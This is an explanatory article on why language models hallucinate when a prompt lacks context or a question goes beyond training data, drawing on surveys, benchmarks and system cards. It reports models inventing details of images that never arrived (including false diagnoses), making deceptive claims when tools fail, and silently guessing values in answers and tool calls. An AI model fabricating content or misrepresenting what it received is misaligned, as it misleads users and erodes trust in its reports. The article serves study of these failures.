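# Hallucination from missing prompt context and from extrapolation beyond training data

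## What the model has to go on, and what counts as a hallucination

In AI research, a hallucination is a plausible statement by a language model that is false or has no support in the prompt, the training data or the world. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. A model asked for the title of a little-known dissertation may give a made-up one, along with a university and a year. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three popular models about Kalai's dissertation, and none gave the correct title or year.

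Much of this invention begins when the prompt lacks something the answer depends on, or when the question goes beyond what the model's training covered.

### How a model writes an answer

A model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text: a common word, or a fragment of a rarer one. The name DEEPSEEK, for example, may reach a model as D, EEP, SEE and K. Given a prompt, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The system picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again on the longer text, until it picks a token that marks the end. As Anh-Hoang, Tran and Nguyen (2025), in *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models*, write it, the probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is a product:

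P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token, given the prompt and everything the model has written so far. These probabilities also depend on the model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that training adjusts.

Suppose a model has to continue "The capital of Canada is" and gives "Ottawa" a probability of 0.6, "Toronto" 0.3 and "Montreal" 0.1. A system that always picks the most likely token writes Ottawa every time, while one that samples from the probabilities writes Toronto in about three runs out of ten. Sampling can therefore produce a false answer even when the model gives the true one a higher probability. Anh-Hoang and colleagues' description of hallucination doesn't cover this case, because they describe it as a false answer getting a higher probability than the true one.

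Temperature, a sampler setting, sharpens or flattens these odds by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to one. At T = 0.5, Ottawa rises to 0.78 and Toronto falls to 0.20; at T = 2, they are 0.47 and 0.33. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) links high temperature to more hallucination because it brings up unlikely tokens. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) warns that low temperature entrenches the most likely token when that token is wrong. These claims are compatible because temperature moves weight among candidates the model has already scored, without adding any information about Canada.

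An early error also stays in the text and can lead to more errors. Lamba and colleagues give the example of a biography in which the model calls a historical figure a doctor instead of a lawyer. Every later token then depends on text that includes this error, so the rest of the life story can be entirely wrong.

No term in the product of next-word probabilities represents whether the text is true. But that doesn't mean the errors come from writing one word at a time. Kalai and colleagues point out that people also speak one word at a time, and that any probability distribution over whole texts also yields a probability for each next word. The information behind the probabilities matters more.

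### The prompt and the weights

A model has two sources of information when it answers. The first is the prompt, which consists of the user's question and anything else the system gives the model for this exchange, such as earlier messages, the developer's instructions, an attached file or web search results. The second is parametric knowledge, which is what the model can state from its trained weights without having it in the prompt.

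*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples that differ in what the model has to go on. In the first, the model has to summarise a news article about a company's quarterly revenue, and the prompt contains every fact it needs. In the second, it has to name the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature with no document attached, so it has only its weights. The model answers Haruki Murakami, but the winner was Jon Fosse.

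Pretraining builds most of the parametric knowledge. The developer trains the model on a huge collection of text, adjusting its weights to lower the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p̂(x) over the training texts x, where p̂(x) is the probability the model gives to x. The loss is low when the model gives high probability to what people wrote, whether it is true or a popular falsehood.

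Pretraining produces a model that completes text, and post-training turns it into an assistant that answers users. Huang and colleagues describe two common post-training steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from pairs of instructions and suitable responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model learns to predict which responses people prefer, and the assistant is trained to produce responses that this second model scores highly.

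The training distribution is the range and frequency of the texts and tasks in all this material. It is very uneven. Einstein's birthday appears many times, for example, while another person's may appear once, in an obituary. The training data also contain nothing from after an end date, called the knowledge cutoff. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model with a September 2023 cutoff that names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, although Paris had since hosted the Games. The weights do not change until the developer retrains the model, so newer facts can reach it only through the prompt.

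### What counts as a hallucination

The meaning of "hallucination" has changed with the technology. According to Liu and colleagues, the word came into use in machine translation, for translations unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then applied it to any passage that the source document did not support, even if the passage was true. With chatbots, which often have no source document, its use spread to false statements in general.

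Researchers still use all these senses. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited 91 text-focused papers with "hallucination" in the title, from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Of these papers, 40% counted any factual error as hallucination, 35% only confident or plausible errors, 21% departures from a supplied document, and 4% contradictions within a single response.

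Whether a reply counts as a hallucination can depend on the source it is checked against. Liu and colleagues imagine a prompt that contains the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London", followed by a question about where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. This reply is correct about the real world but wrong according to the passage. They would require anyone who measures hallucination to specify what counts as true, how much of it the model has access to, and which source takes priority when two conflict.

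Two pairs of terms recur in this literature. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source in the prompt, while an extrinsic one adds something that the source neither supports nor refutes. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) gives the example of summarizing an article that says the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. Saying that the agency rejected the vaccine is an intrinsic hallucination, and mentioning Chinese tests of a COVID-19 vaccine is an extrinsic one. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) set out the second pair, faithfulness (agreement with the source) and factuality (agreement with the world). Huang and colleagues based their classification on this second pair, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still uses it. Bang and colleagues redefine "extrinsic"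 to mean inconsistent with the training data. By that definition, the Tokyo answer is out of date but is not a hallucination.

A fabrication is a hallucination that the model made up rather than copied from a false source. Huang and colleagues' example is the claim that building the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed. Some would like "fabrication" to replace "hallucination" altogether, and Kim and colleagues cite a study in which about 40% of researchers preferred it.

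Abstention means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". It can be unhelpful, but it is not a hallucination, and a model that always abstained would never say anything false. Researchers often don't distinguish abstention from hallucination. Of the 24 first authors Kim and colleagues surveyed, 23 said the field should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so.

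### Three places where an answer can fail

The information a model needs may be **missing from the prompt**. Suppose an employee asks a chatbot how much notice her contract requires her to give, but forgets to attach the contract. The clause is in a file on her computer, and training on more public text would not have supplied it. But the model has very probably learned from many employment contracts, in which one month is a common notice period. If it answers "one month", the figure comes from those other contracts.

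The missing context can be what the user meant by a word, rather than a file. Kalai and colleagues mention a user who asks about phones, meaning land lines, and gets an answer about cellphones. Their mathematical account of errors leaves this case out because the error can't be identified from the prompt and response alone.

**Missing from training.** An obscure person's birthday may appear nowhere in the training text, or too rarely for the model to learn it. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday, and told it to respond only "if you know". In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. The prompt was complete, since it named the person and specified the format of the answer. But a birthday is arbitrary and cannot be inferred from a name or a career, so a model whose training did not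 supply the date has no way to work it out.

**Present in training but false.** Many texts credit Thomas Edison with inventing the light bulb, although he improved on earlier designs. A model that names Edison as the inventor repeats an inherited error, which is a false statement contained in its training data. Huang and colleagues use this example to illustrate what the literature calls an imitative falsehood. Bang and colleagues would not call it a hallucination, because they exempt any statement that some part of the training data supports.

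A user who sees only the finished sentence may be unable to tell these cases apart. They differ in where the model would have needed to get the right information. Surveys of the field mostly sort causes by the stage of the model's lifecycle at which they arise instead.

### How surveys sort the causes

Huang and colleagues group the causes of hallucination under data, training and inference (when the finished model responds to prompts). The data causes include misinformation in the training text and what they call the knowledge boundary, which covers rare facts, recent facts and copyrighted works that developers could not use.

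Lamba and colleagues use the same three headings but list different causes under them, and they acknowledge that the categories may overlap. Their inference heading includes "Input Conflicts", which covers ambiguous, contradictory and underspecified prompts, and "Extrapolation Beyond Training Data", where a model responds with high confidence to inputs outside its training distribution. In their example, a model asked for the population of Atlantis can give a specific number even though the city is not real. They pair each cause with a trigger and a visible result. A question outside the training distribution leads to confident fabrication, and an underspecified prompt leads to answers that change from one prompt to the next.

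Anh-Hoang and colleagues distinguish prompting-induced hallucinations, which come from vague, underspecified or misleading prompts, from model-internal ones, which come from the model's architecture, training data or way of generating text. They propose two measures, Prompt Sensitivity and Model Variability, to estimate how much the prompt and the model each contribute.

Cossio uses the headings data, model and prompt, and puts "generalization to unseen cases", such as rare diseases and novel treatments, under model. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) separates the model's training and design, the training data, and the context at inference time. Bang and colleagues list unseen or limited knowledge, contradictory or noisy data and inputs, and modelling errors. The table shows where the three failures fall in five of these schemes.

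| Survey | Missing from the prompt | Missing from training | Present in training but false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | No heading of its own | Data (knowledge boundary) | Data (misinformation and biases) |
| Lamba and colleagues | Inference (input conflicts) | Inference (extrapolation beyond training data) | Data (biased or low-quality data) |
| Anh-Hoang and colleagues | Prompting-induced | Model-internal | Model-internal |
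| Cossio | Prompt (prompting methods) | Data (knowledge boundary) and model (unseen cases) | Data (imitative falsehoods) |
| Bang and colleagues | No heading of its own | Unseen or limited knowledge | Not a hallucination |

Kim and colleagues instead classify wrong answers by testing the model's behaviour. They put each question to a model in 30 paraphrases, with several sets of instructions and five sampling settings, none of which adds a hint. If any version produces the right answer, they call the original error a semantic illusion, meaning that the model had the knowledge but did not use it on the first attempt. If every version fails and the model never expresses uncertainty, they call the error a confabulation and infer that the model probably lacks the knowledge or cannot retrieve it. The labels stabilised after about ten paraphrases. A label of confabulation is still provisional,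 since another wording might produce the right answer. The test also covers only parametric knowledge, because rewording a question cannot supply a contract clause that the user never attached.

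## How a gap in the prompt becomes an invented answer

The employee who forgot to attach her contract gets an answer based on other people's contracts. A formula from probability theory shows how the model arrives at that answer and how often such answers can be right.

### From a missing detail to a single answer

Call the prompt x, a possible answer y, and the detail that the prompt omits c. Here c is the notice period in the employee's contract. A model that could see c would give each answer a probability p(y | x, c). Without c, the probability of an answer is an average over the values that c could have, with each value weighted by how likely it is given the prompt:

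p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, c) × p(c | x)

The sum runs over every possible value of c, and statisticians call the result a mixture. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu et al., 2023) uses this formula to measure how much of a model's uncertainty comes from an unclear question. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu et al., 2026) applies it to conversations, with the user's intention as the missing detail. A real model follows the formula only approximately, because nothing forces its answer to an unclear question to equal the average of its answers to the clarified versions.

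Suppose that, among employees who send this question, 50% have a contract with a 30-day notice period, 20% have 60 days and 30% have 90 days. Suppose also that the model has learned these proportions exactly and never misreads a contract it can see. Then p(y | x, c) is 1 when the answer matches the contract and 0 when it doesn't, so the probability of the answer "30 days" is

1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.3 = 0.5

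The same sum gives 0.2 for "60 days" and 0.3 for "90 days".

The system then has to pick one. If it always picks the most likely answer, it tells every employee "30 days" and is right for half of them. If it samples from the probabilities, it is right only 38% of the time (0.5² + 0.2² + 0.3² = 0.38). No other way of choosing gets above 50%, because every other answer has only a 30% or 20% chance of being right.

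The employee sees only the answer the model chose. The model would also write "Your notice period is 30 days" if it had read a 30-day contract, so the wording doesn't show her that the figure is a guess. If she then asks for a resignation letter, the model can use that guess to calculate a leaving date and include it in the letter.

The weights p(c | x) come from the texts and users that training covered, which may not resemble the person asking. *Who won the last elections?* (Huang, 2025), a master's thesis on underspecified questions, gives the example of a user who asked Llama-3.3-70B "When did we become a unified country?" The model took "we" to mean the United States, so its answer was of little use to anyone from elsewhere. Liu and colleagues say that when a prompt omits something critical, the model falls back on an "average user" and assumes the intention that was most common in training.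 They argue that a larger model would fit this average more closely but still have no information about the individual.

### Why training cannot remove the uncertainty

Better training helps a model that has the proportions wrong. If a model mistook 90 days for the most common period and always gave that answer, it would be right 30% of the time, and learning the true proportions would raise this to 50%. Training can't raise it further, because two employees with different contracts can type the same question, and the model has to give the same probabilities for identical input.

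Hou and colleagues distinguish missing context from ordinary ignorance. A model has epistemic uncertainty when it lacks the knowledge to predict an answer that is predictable in principle. Their example is "What is 2+3?" for a model that hasn't learned arithmetic. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question or the data. "Who is the president of this country?" has no single answer even for a model that knows every president, because the question specifies neither the country nor the date.

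They measure uncertainty as entropy, which is zero when one answer has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads over more answers. The total splits into two parts:

H(Y | X) = I(Y; C | X) + average of H(Y | X, C)

H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about the answer Y when the model has only the prompt X. H(Y | X, C) is the uncertainty that remains after a clarification C fills the gap. The difference between the two is the mutual information I(Y; C | X), which measures how much of the uncertainty came from the gap in the prompt.

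With the contract figures above, the total uncertainty is about 1.49 bits. Adding the contract to the prompt removes all of it, so it all comes from the gap. For Adam Kalai's birthday, which DeepSeek-V3 got wrong three times, the uncertainty comes from missing knowledge instead. A model that treats all 365 days as equally likely has about 8.5 bits of uncertainty, which learning the date in training would eliminate but clarifying the question would not reduce.

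Hou and colleagues estimate the two parts of the uncertainty by generating several clarifications of a question, such as "This country refers to the US", and running the model on each. If the answers change with the clarification, the question was ambiguous. If the model stays unsure under every clarification, it probably lacks the knowledge. The method depends on how well the clarifications cover what users might mean. But the older method, which compares several versions of a model on the same question, did worse at spotting ambiguity. When Hou and colleagues imitated it by giving ChatGPT different sets of worked examples, the estimated aleatoric uncertainty was nearly the same for ambiguous and unambiguous questions.

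The limit applies to a fixed prompt. Adding the notice clause to the prompt removes the uncertainty, and Liu and colleagues point out that a record of the user's earlier conversations can also narrow the possibilities.

Kalai and colleagues prove lower bounds on how often a model errs, for example on facts too rare to learn, but their theory leaves out missing context, so the bounds don't measure the errors it causes. Their proofs classify every plausible pair of prompt and response as valid or erroneous. The question about notice paired with the answer "30 days" fits neither group, because the answer is right for some employees and wrong for others. The theory also assumes that the training data contain only valid responses. If those data included the question with all three answers, each true for the person who wrote it, all three would count as valid. A model that always answered "30 days"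 would have an error rate of zero on this question but misinform half the people who asked it. Kalai and colleagues call this problem latent context, and suggest extending the theory to include context that is absent from the prompt but available for judging errors.

### What goes missing from a prompt

People often leave things out of ordinary conversation. Huang explains that this saves the speaker effort and rarely causes trouble, because the listener can fill the gaps from the setting, the conversation so far and shared knowledge. Chatbot users do the same, although the chatbot has much less of that context. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which annotators had to convey a complete instruction through a chat window and did so only 34% of the time.

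Sometimes a prompt can be read in several ways. "We" could refer to any country, and "the last elections" could be local or national. If the model picks the wrong reading, it often produces a true statement about something the user didn't ask about, so fact-checking the answer alone would not reveal the mistake.

In other prompts the wording is clear but a value is missing, as with the notice period. *When and What to Ask* (2026) tests models on questions with known answers after removing or blurring a detail the answer depends on, such as the subject area, the time period or a hard limit like a dosage range. These gaps lead most directly to fabrication, because the answer needs a specific value and the model can always supply a typical one.

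A prompt can also omit what the answer is for or who will use it. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who writes instructions for a trip-planning chatbot. The instructions cover its tone and tell it to ask about interests, but they don't mention visas or the weather. If a user asks for a seven-day trip to China, the chatbot can write an itinerary that contains nothing false, yet the traveller may be refused entry for lack of a visa. That answer is poor, but it would become a hallucination if the chatbot assumed the traveller's nationality without saying so and added that no visa was needed.

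### When a filled gap counts as a hallucination

The chatbot could tell the employee that 30 days' notice is common but that her contract may differ. This reply makes the assumption explicit and is true whatever her contract requires. The chatbot could instead tell her that if she resigns today, she can leave in 30 days. This leaves the assumption unstated, and she may not notice that the date depends on a notice period that was missing from the prompt. Or it could say that her contract requires 30 days' notice, which presents the guess as a fact about the document.

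With the proportions above, the silent version and the assertion are each wrong for half the employees, and those wrong answers are fabrications. Under definitions that require support from the prompt, the assertion is a hallucination even when it happens to be right.

Some silent assumptions are harmless. A user who asks for a pancake recipe without saying how many servings will probably be happy with a recipe for four, and can see the number and change it. Filling a gap is a reasonable default when one value is far more likely than the others and a wrong guess is easy to notice and correct. The notice period meets neither condition. The best guess is right only half the time, and an employee who relies on it may leave too early and break her contract.

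Models often make unstated assumptions when they do work for people. *AssumptionMiner* (2026) examined 180 pieces of model-written code and found at least two such assumptions in every task, with an average of 3.8. They involved things such as data format, error handling, and security. A programmer could find them only by inspecting the code. Automatic repair doesn't reliably catch them, because code built on a wrong assumption can still pass its tests.

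Deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports, have a similar problem. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) tested three of them on queries with details left out. The agents often returned a well-cited report on a broader or different question, usually without noting that details were missing. Even when the citations are accurate, the conclusions they support may not apply to the user's situation.

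There is no agreed rule for which assumptions a reader may make. *Know Your Limits* (2026) had models judge whether a legal conclusion follows from a given text. Across all the models and methods tested, the most common error was accepting a conclusion that the text left open, which suggests that the models supplied the missing step. Formal logic programs tended to make the opposite error, leaving conclusions open because the text hadn't stated some constraint. The human annotators also disagreed mostly about whether a conclusion followed from the text or was left open.

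The answer keys used to grade models can also contain unstated assumptions. Huang found many underspecified questions in widely used question-answering datasets, and leading models scored worse on them than on fully specified ones. Part of that gap may come from the datasets, because when a key accepts only one answer, a model loses points for an answer that fits another reasonable reading of the question. A low score on such questions is therefore weak evidence that the model invented something.

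### How well models guess unstated requirements

Yang and colleagues measured how often models do what a developer wanted but did not write down. They assembled 60 plausible requirements, 20 each for explaining code, advising on trips and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated only ten of the 20 requirements for its task. Scripts and a language model checked the outputs against all 20, stated or not. In a sample that the researchers checked by hand, the language model's verdicts matched human ones 95.6% of the time.

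The main comparison used Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini, which newer models have since replaced. In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. That share was 70.7% for requirements about format, such as opening with a summary, and 22.9% for those that apply only under certain conditions, such as warning about the weather. The mixture formula helps explain the difference. Most users want a readable format, so the model's most likely guess is usually right. A weather warning matters for only some trips, and the typical answer leaves it out.

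These correct guesses were fragile. GPT-4o's August 2024 version was 48% less likely than its May 2024 version to produce text that readers could skim, unless the prompt asked for it. Across the updates that Yang and colleagues studied, 5.9% of unstated requirements lost more than 20% in accuracy, almost twice the share for stated ones. Accuracy on unstated requirements also varied more than twice as much as accuracy on stated ones when the rest of the prompt changed. An update can change p(c | x) while the developer's prompt stays the same, but if the prompt states c, the model no longer has to guess it.

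Stating everything in the prompt can also cause problems, because models may miss more requirements when there are many. GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B met 98.7% of requirements on average when each prompt contained only one. With 19 in the same prompt, GPT-4o met 85.0% and Llama met 79.7%.

These numbers describe preferences, which a model can learn from many examples, so we can't use them to estimate how often it guesses a missing fact correctly.

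### How an early guess persists in a conversation

In a conversation, the user often supplies the missing detail a few messages later. Laban and colleagues tested whether this corrects an earlier wrong guess. They took 600 instructions from existing benchmarks, covering Python programming, database queries, software commands, maths problems, table captions and document summaries. They split each instruction into pieces that together contained the same information.

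In one of the maths problems, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he needs to have 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the rate, the target and the melting in separate messages. A model that has only the rate and the target so far can divide 60 by 20 and answer three hours, without stating its assumption that no snowballs melt. With melting included, the net rate is 12 an hour and the right answer is five hours.

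Laban and colleagues ran 15 models through more than 200,000 simulated conversations in which GPT-4o-mini played the user and chose which piece of the instruction to reveal next. For most tasks, the conversation continued after a wrong answer until the model answered correctly or the pieces ran out. Even so, scores averaged 39% lower than when the same models received the full instruction in one message. When the models received all the pieces as a list in one message, they kept 95.1% of the full-instruction score, so splitting the instruction had lost little information.

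Most of the decline came from inconsistency. A model's score in its best runs, which Laban and colleagues call aptitude, fell by 16% on average, while the gap between its best and worst runs on the same instruction rose by 112%. Setting the temperature to zero still left a gap of around 30 points in the two models they tested.

Early answers went with worse results. On the programming and maths tasks, conversations in which the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the exchange scored 30.9 out of 100 on average. When the first attempt came in the last fifth, the average was 64.4. This comparison can't prove that the early answers did the harm, since models may jump in early on problems they would have failed anyway. A further experiment, on four of the tasks, gives better evidence because it changed what the model received:

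| What the model received | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Full instruction in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces as a list in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, then a final message repeating them all | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| One new piece per message, with all earlier pieces repeated | 61.8 | 65.3 |

In the fourth row, the last message contains everything in the second row's list, and the model has had extra chances to answer. Even so, GPT-4o scored 76.6, compared with 90.9 in the second row. The fourth row adds only the earlier conversation, including the model's own replies. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) removed the models' earlier replies from multi-turn maths problems, and performance partly recovered. In the cases that recovered, those replies had often distracted or confused the models.

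Long conversations don't always make models perform worse. Laban and colleagues also had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translate a German document, two sentences per message, and neither model's score fell. A new sentence seldom changes the translation of an earlier one, so the models had few wrong assumptions to correct.

Laban's team later retested models from GPT-5 onward and found that the loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some models lost only 10–20% on the Python tasks. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found the same problem outside the original six tasks, in questions that require several linked facts. Letting the models retrieve documents did not remove it, and the best retrieval method had the largest absolute drop.

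Researchers disagree about the cause. In *Intent Mismatch*, Liu and colleagues ran four of Laban's tasks with the pieces in a more natural order. GPT-5.2 averaged 48.5%, compared with a reported 92.7% with full instructions (the four task scores average 91%). DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, which reasons at length before it answers, fell from 94.7% to 60.8%. Liu and colleagues conclude that neither scale nor reasoning can close the gap, because the user's intention is missing from the text. They add that weak and strong models lose a similar share of their performance, about 60%, but in Laban's results roughly 60% is the share that models keep.

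Their argument holds for the first message, when the model can't know that snowballs melt. It is much weaker for the last one, because by then the user has supplied all the information. The remaining problem is a failure to drop an old assumption, which training can reduce. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, first to hold back or ask while information was missing, and then to answer the final message as they would answer the same information in a single prompt. On the maths task, the trained models reached 92–100% of their original single-message performance. The training taught them to wait for the missing numbers and then use them, rather than to guess them better at the start.

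## Missing files, missing images and documents that lack the answer

In the snowball conversations that Laban and colleagues simulated, the user eventually supplied the missing numbers. In many real requests, the missing information is never supplied. A user asks for a summary of "the attached report" without attaching it, or an image fails to upload and no error message appears, so the model receives a question about something it doesn't have.

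These gaps should be easier for a model to handle than a vague question. If a prompt asks about "this chart" but contains no chart, a model that answers anyway has missed a gap it could have detected from the prompt alone. In contrast, nothing in the first snowball message revealed that snowballs melt.

### Images that never reached the model

OpenAI tested its models on CharXiv, a set of questions about charts, with all the charts removed. Its reasoning model o3 gave confident answers about the missing charts 86.7% of the time, and the newer GPT-5 did so 9% of the time (*Introducing GPT-5*, 2025).

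The improvement didn't last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published four months later, reports safety tests of GPT-5.2. When prompts set strict rules about the output, GPT-5.2 Thinking attempted an answer without the image 88.8% of the time, compared with 34.3% for GPT-5.1 Thinking. When the rules were lenient, the figures were 54% and 34.1%. The 9% for GPT-5 isn't directly comparable, because it counts confident answers and the later test counts any attempt.

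OpenAI traced part of the increase to instructions such as "Only output an integer". A model can't follow this instruction and also say that the image is missing, and GPT-5.2 usually kept to the format and invented a number. GPT-5.2 also answered more often than GPT-5.1 when the rules were lenient. Although GPT-5.2 did worse with missing images, OpenAI measured a fall in deceptive replies, including fabricated facts and citations, from 7.7% to 1.6% in ordinary ChatGPT traffic over the same period.

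For *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions that refer to an image, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" There were ten questions in each of 20 categories, including medicine, geography and reading text in pictures. The researchers sent each question as written, with no image, output rules or other instructions. They counted a reply as a "mirage" if it described visual details without expressing doubt or mentioning that the image was missing. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers added the kind of instructions that benchmark testers commonly use, most models produced them 90–100% of the time.

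Asadi and colleagues distinguish mirages from hallucinations. They use "hallucination" only for invented details within an otherwise real situation, such as a false citation in an essay. In a mirage, the model invents the situation as well. Under the broader definition used here, a mirage is a hallucination because nothing in the prompt supports the description. It is also a fabrication because the model had no false picture to copy.

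The models' descriptions of missing images included specific details, such as licence plates and expiry dates. To see what models invent in medicine, the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose absent chest X-rays, brain MRIs, heart traces, pathology slides and photos of skin, 200 times for each type. "Normal" and no diagnosis at all were among the most common results, but diseases were much more common in total. They included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. Someone whose photo of a harmless mole fails to upload could therefore receive a cancer diagnosis.

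The mixture formula suggests one reason for this bias. The absent image is the missing detail c, and the model fills it in from the images that usually accompany such questions. People tend to write about a skin photo when something is wrong with the skin, so the typical photo discussed in the training text may show disease even though most skin is healthy. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

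Another possible cause is the training data. According to *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), it pairs every question with its proper image, so the model never learns how to respond when the image is missing or mismatched. The model then answers as if it had worked out the image from the question. When the researchers trained models to decline, mirages on blank images disappeared. The remaining mirages occurred mostly when the model received a real image of the right kind that wasn't the one the question was about, such as another patient's scan. That case is harder because a question about a chest X-ray may contain nothing that identifies the patient. The trained models also sometimes declined to answer questions about valid images.

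A separate program can also check the image before the user sees the answer. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 14 vision-language models on 19,004 samples, some with unrelated, blank or noisy images, and found mirage rates between 57.3% and 75.0%. Their detector uses CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. It measures how closely the question matches parts of the image at successive stages of CLIP's processing, and withholds the answer when the match is poor. The detector alone reduced the mirage rate to 7.5%, and combining it with other detectors reduced the rate to 5.9–7.2%.

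### Correct answers without the image

A model that invents an image can still answer the question correctly. MicroVQA is a benchmark of 1,042 multiple-choice questions about microscope images, with five options each, so random guessing would get about 20% right. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 answered 456 of them (44%) correctly without the images, compared with 61.5% with them. Across six benchmarks, four models kept on average 70–80% of their normal accuracy without any images.

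Much of this comes from clues in the text. The researchers trained a small model that can't process images on questions about chest X-rays to show how far such clues can go. On questions held back from training, it beat every large model they tested and scored more than ten percentage points above the average radiologist. It also wrote explanations that referred to features of X-rays it had never received. A grader who checks only the chosen option would mark many of its answers correct and miss the fabricated evidence.

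GPT-5.1 did worse when the prompt said that the image was missing and asked for the best guess. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of university-level questions, its accuracy was lower in 23 of 30 subjects, higher in five and equal in two. Asadi and colleagues suggest that models have two modes, a cautious one when they are told to guess and another that exploits hidden patterns in the benchmark when they proceed as if the image were there. The extra instruction may instead have just pushed the model towards cautious options, and the experiment can't show which explanation is right. Either way, a test that counts only correct answers would give the model a higher score for acting as if it had seen the image than for guessing openly.

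Asadi and colleagues then tried to clean the benchmarks by removing every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. Only 240 MicroVQA questions were left, and GPT-5.1 answered 15.4% of them correctly with the images. That is below chance because removing questions where textual clues led to the right option leaves a larger share where the clues point to a wrong one. They warn against treating the cleaned scores as absolute measures of visual ability.

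A mirage is even harder to detect when the image is present, because a model that ignores an X-ray and bases its answer on the question might write the same sentence it would have written after examining the image. *Mirage Probes* (2026) addresses this by comparing the answer each model gives to a question with the image, M(x, q), to the answer it gives without it, M(∅, q). Matching answers suggest that the image made no difference, but they don't prove it, because the image may have confirmed what the question's wording already suggested.

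### Missing numbers, missing tools and false premises

The missing item can be a number in a maths problem. Suppose a user asks how long Jay needs to have 60 snowballs and says that 8 melt every hour, but never says how fast he makes them. No single number is correct, so a model can give only a formula. If Jay makes r snowballs an hour, he needs 60/(r − 8) hours, and if r is 8 or less he never reaches 60. A model that answers "five hours" has assumed a rate of 20, perhaps because similar problems often use round numbers. Its arithmetic could be correct, so checking it would not reveal the mistake.

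When a model operates other software, a similar guess can turn into an action. A tool call is a structured request to another program, with a value for each field the program requires. If a user asks an assistant to book a restaurant table for Friday without saying how many people are coming, the assistant can ask, or it can guess and enter "2" in the required field. The program will accept that number even if the party is six, and the mistake may go unnoticed until the group arrives.

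*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, describes tests for "input hallucinations", in which the model claims to have tools it wasn't given or invents the content of missing inputs. One set of 500 prompts contains tasks that need an unavailable tool, such as one for running code or querying a database. Another 500 prompts refer to missing attachments or have similar gaps.

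OpenAI tested models on questions that required web browsing while every call to the browsing tool returned an error. The deception rate was 9.4% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 9.1% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. On coding tasks designed to be impossible, the rate rose from 17.6% for GPT-5.1 to 25.6% for GPT-5.2. In some of those tasks, the request didn't match the code the model had received, and GPT-5.2 tended to write the whole missing program from scratch. OpenAI considers this arguably benign because the model made a genuine attempt instead of falsely claiming success. A user would still need to know that the new program wasn't the one they had asked about.

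A false-premise question differs from all of these because the prompt is complete but wrong. If a user asks when Canada moved its capital to Toronto, no added detail could make any date correct, so the model has to reject the assumption. The same applies to Lamba and colleagues' question about the population of Atlantis, or to a question about what two people said at a meeting that never took place.

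A prompt can both lack an image and contain a false premise. "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" assumes that an X-ray is attached and that it shows a fracture. Attaching an X-ray of healthy ribs would supply the image, but the question would still falsely assume a fracture.

### Documents that are relevant but insufficient

Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search system finds passages related to the question and adds them to the prompt. These passages can supply information that is missing from the training data or outdated there. But the search can also return passages on the right subject that don't contain the answer, and these look much more like evidence than a blank image does.

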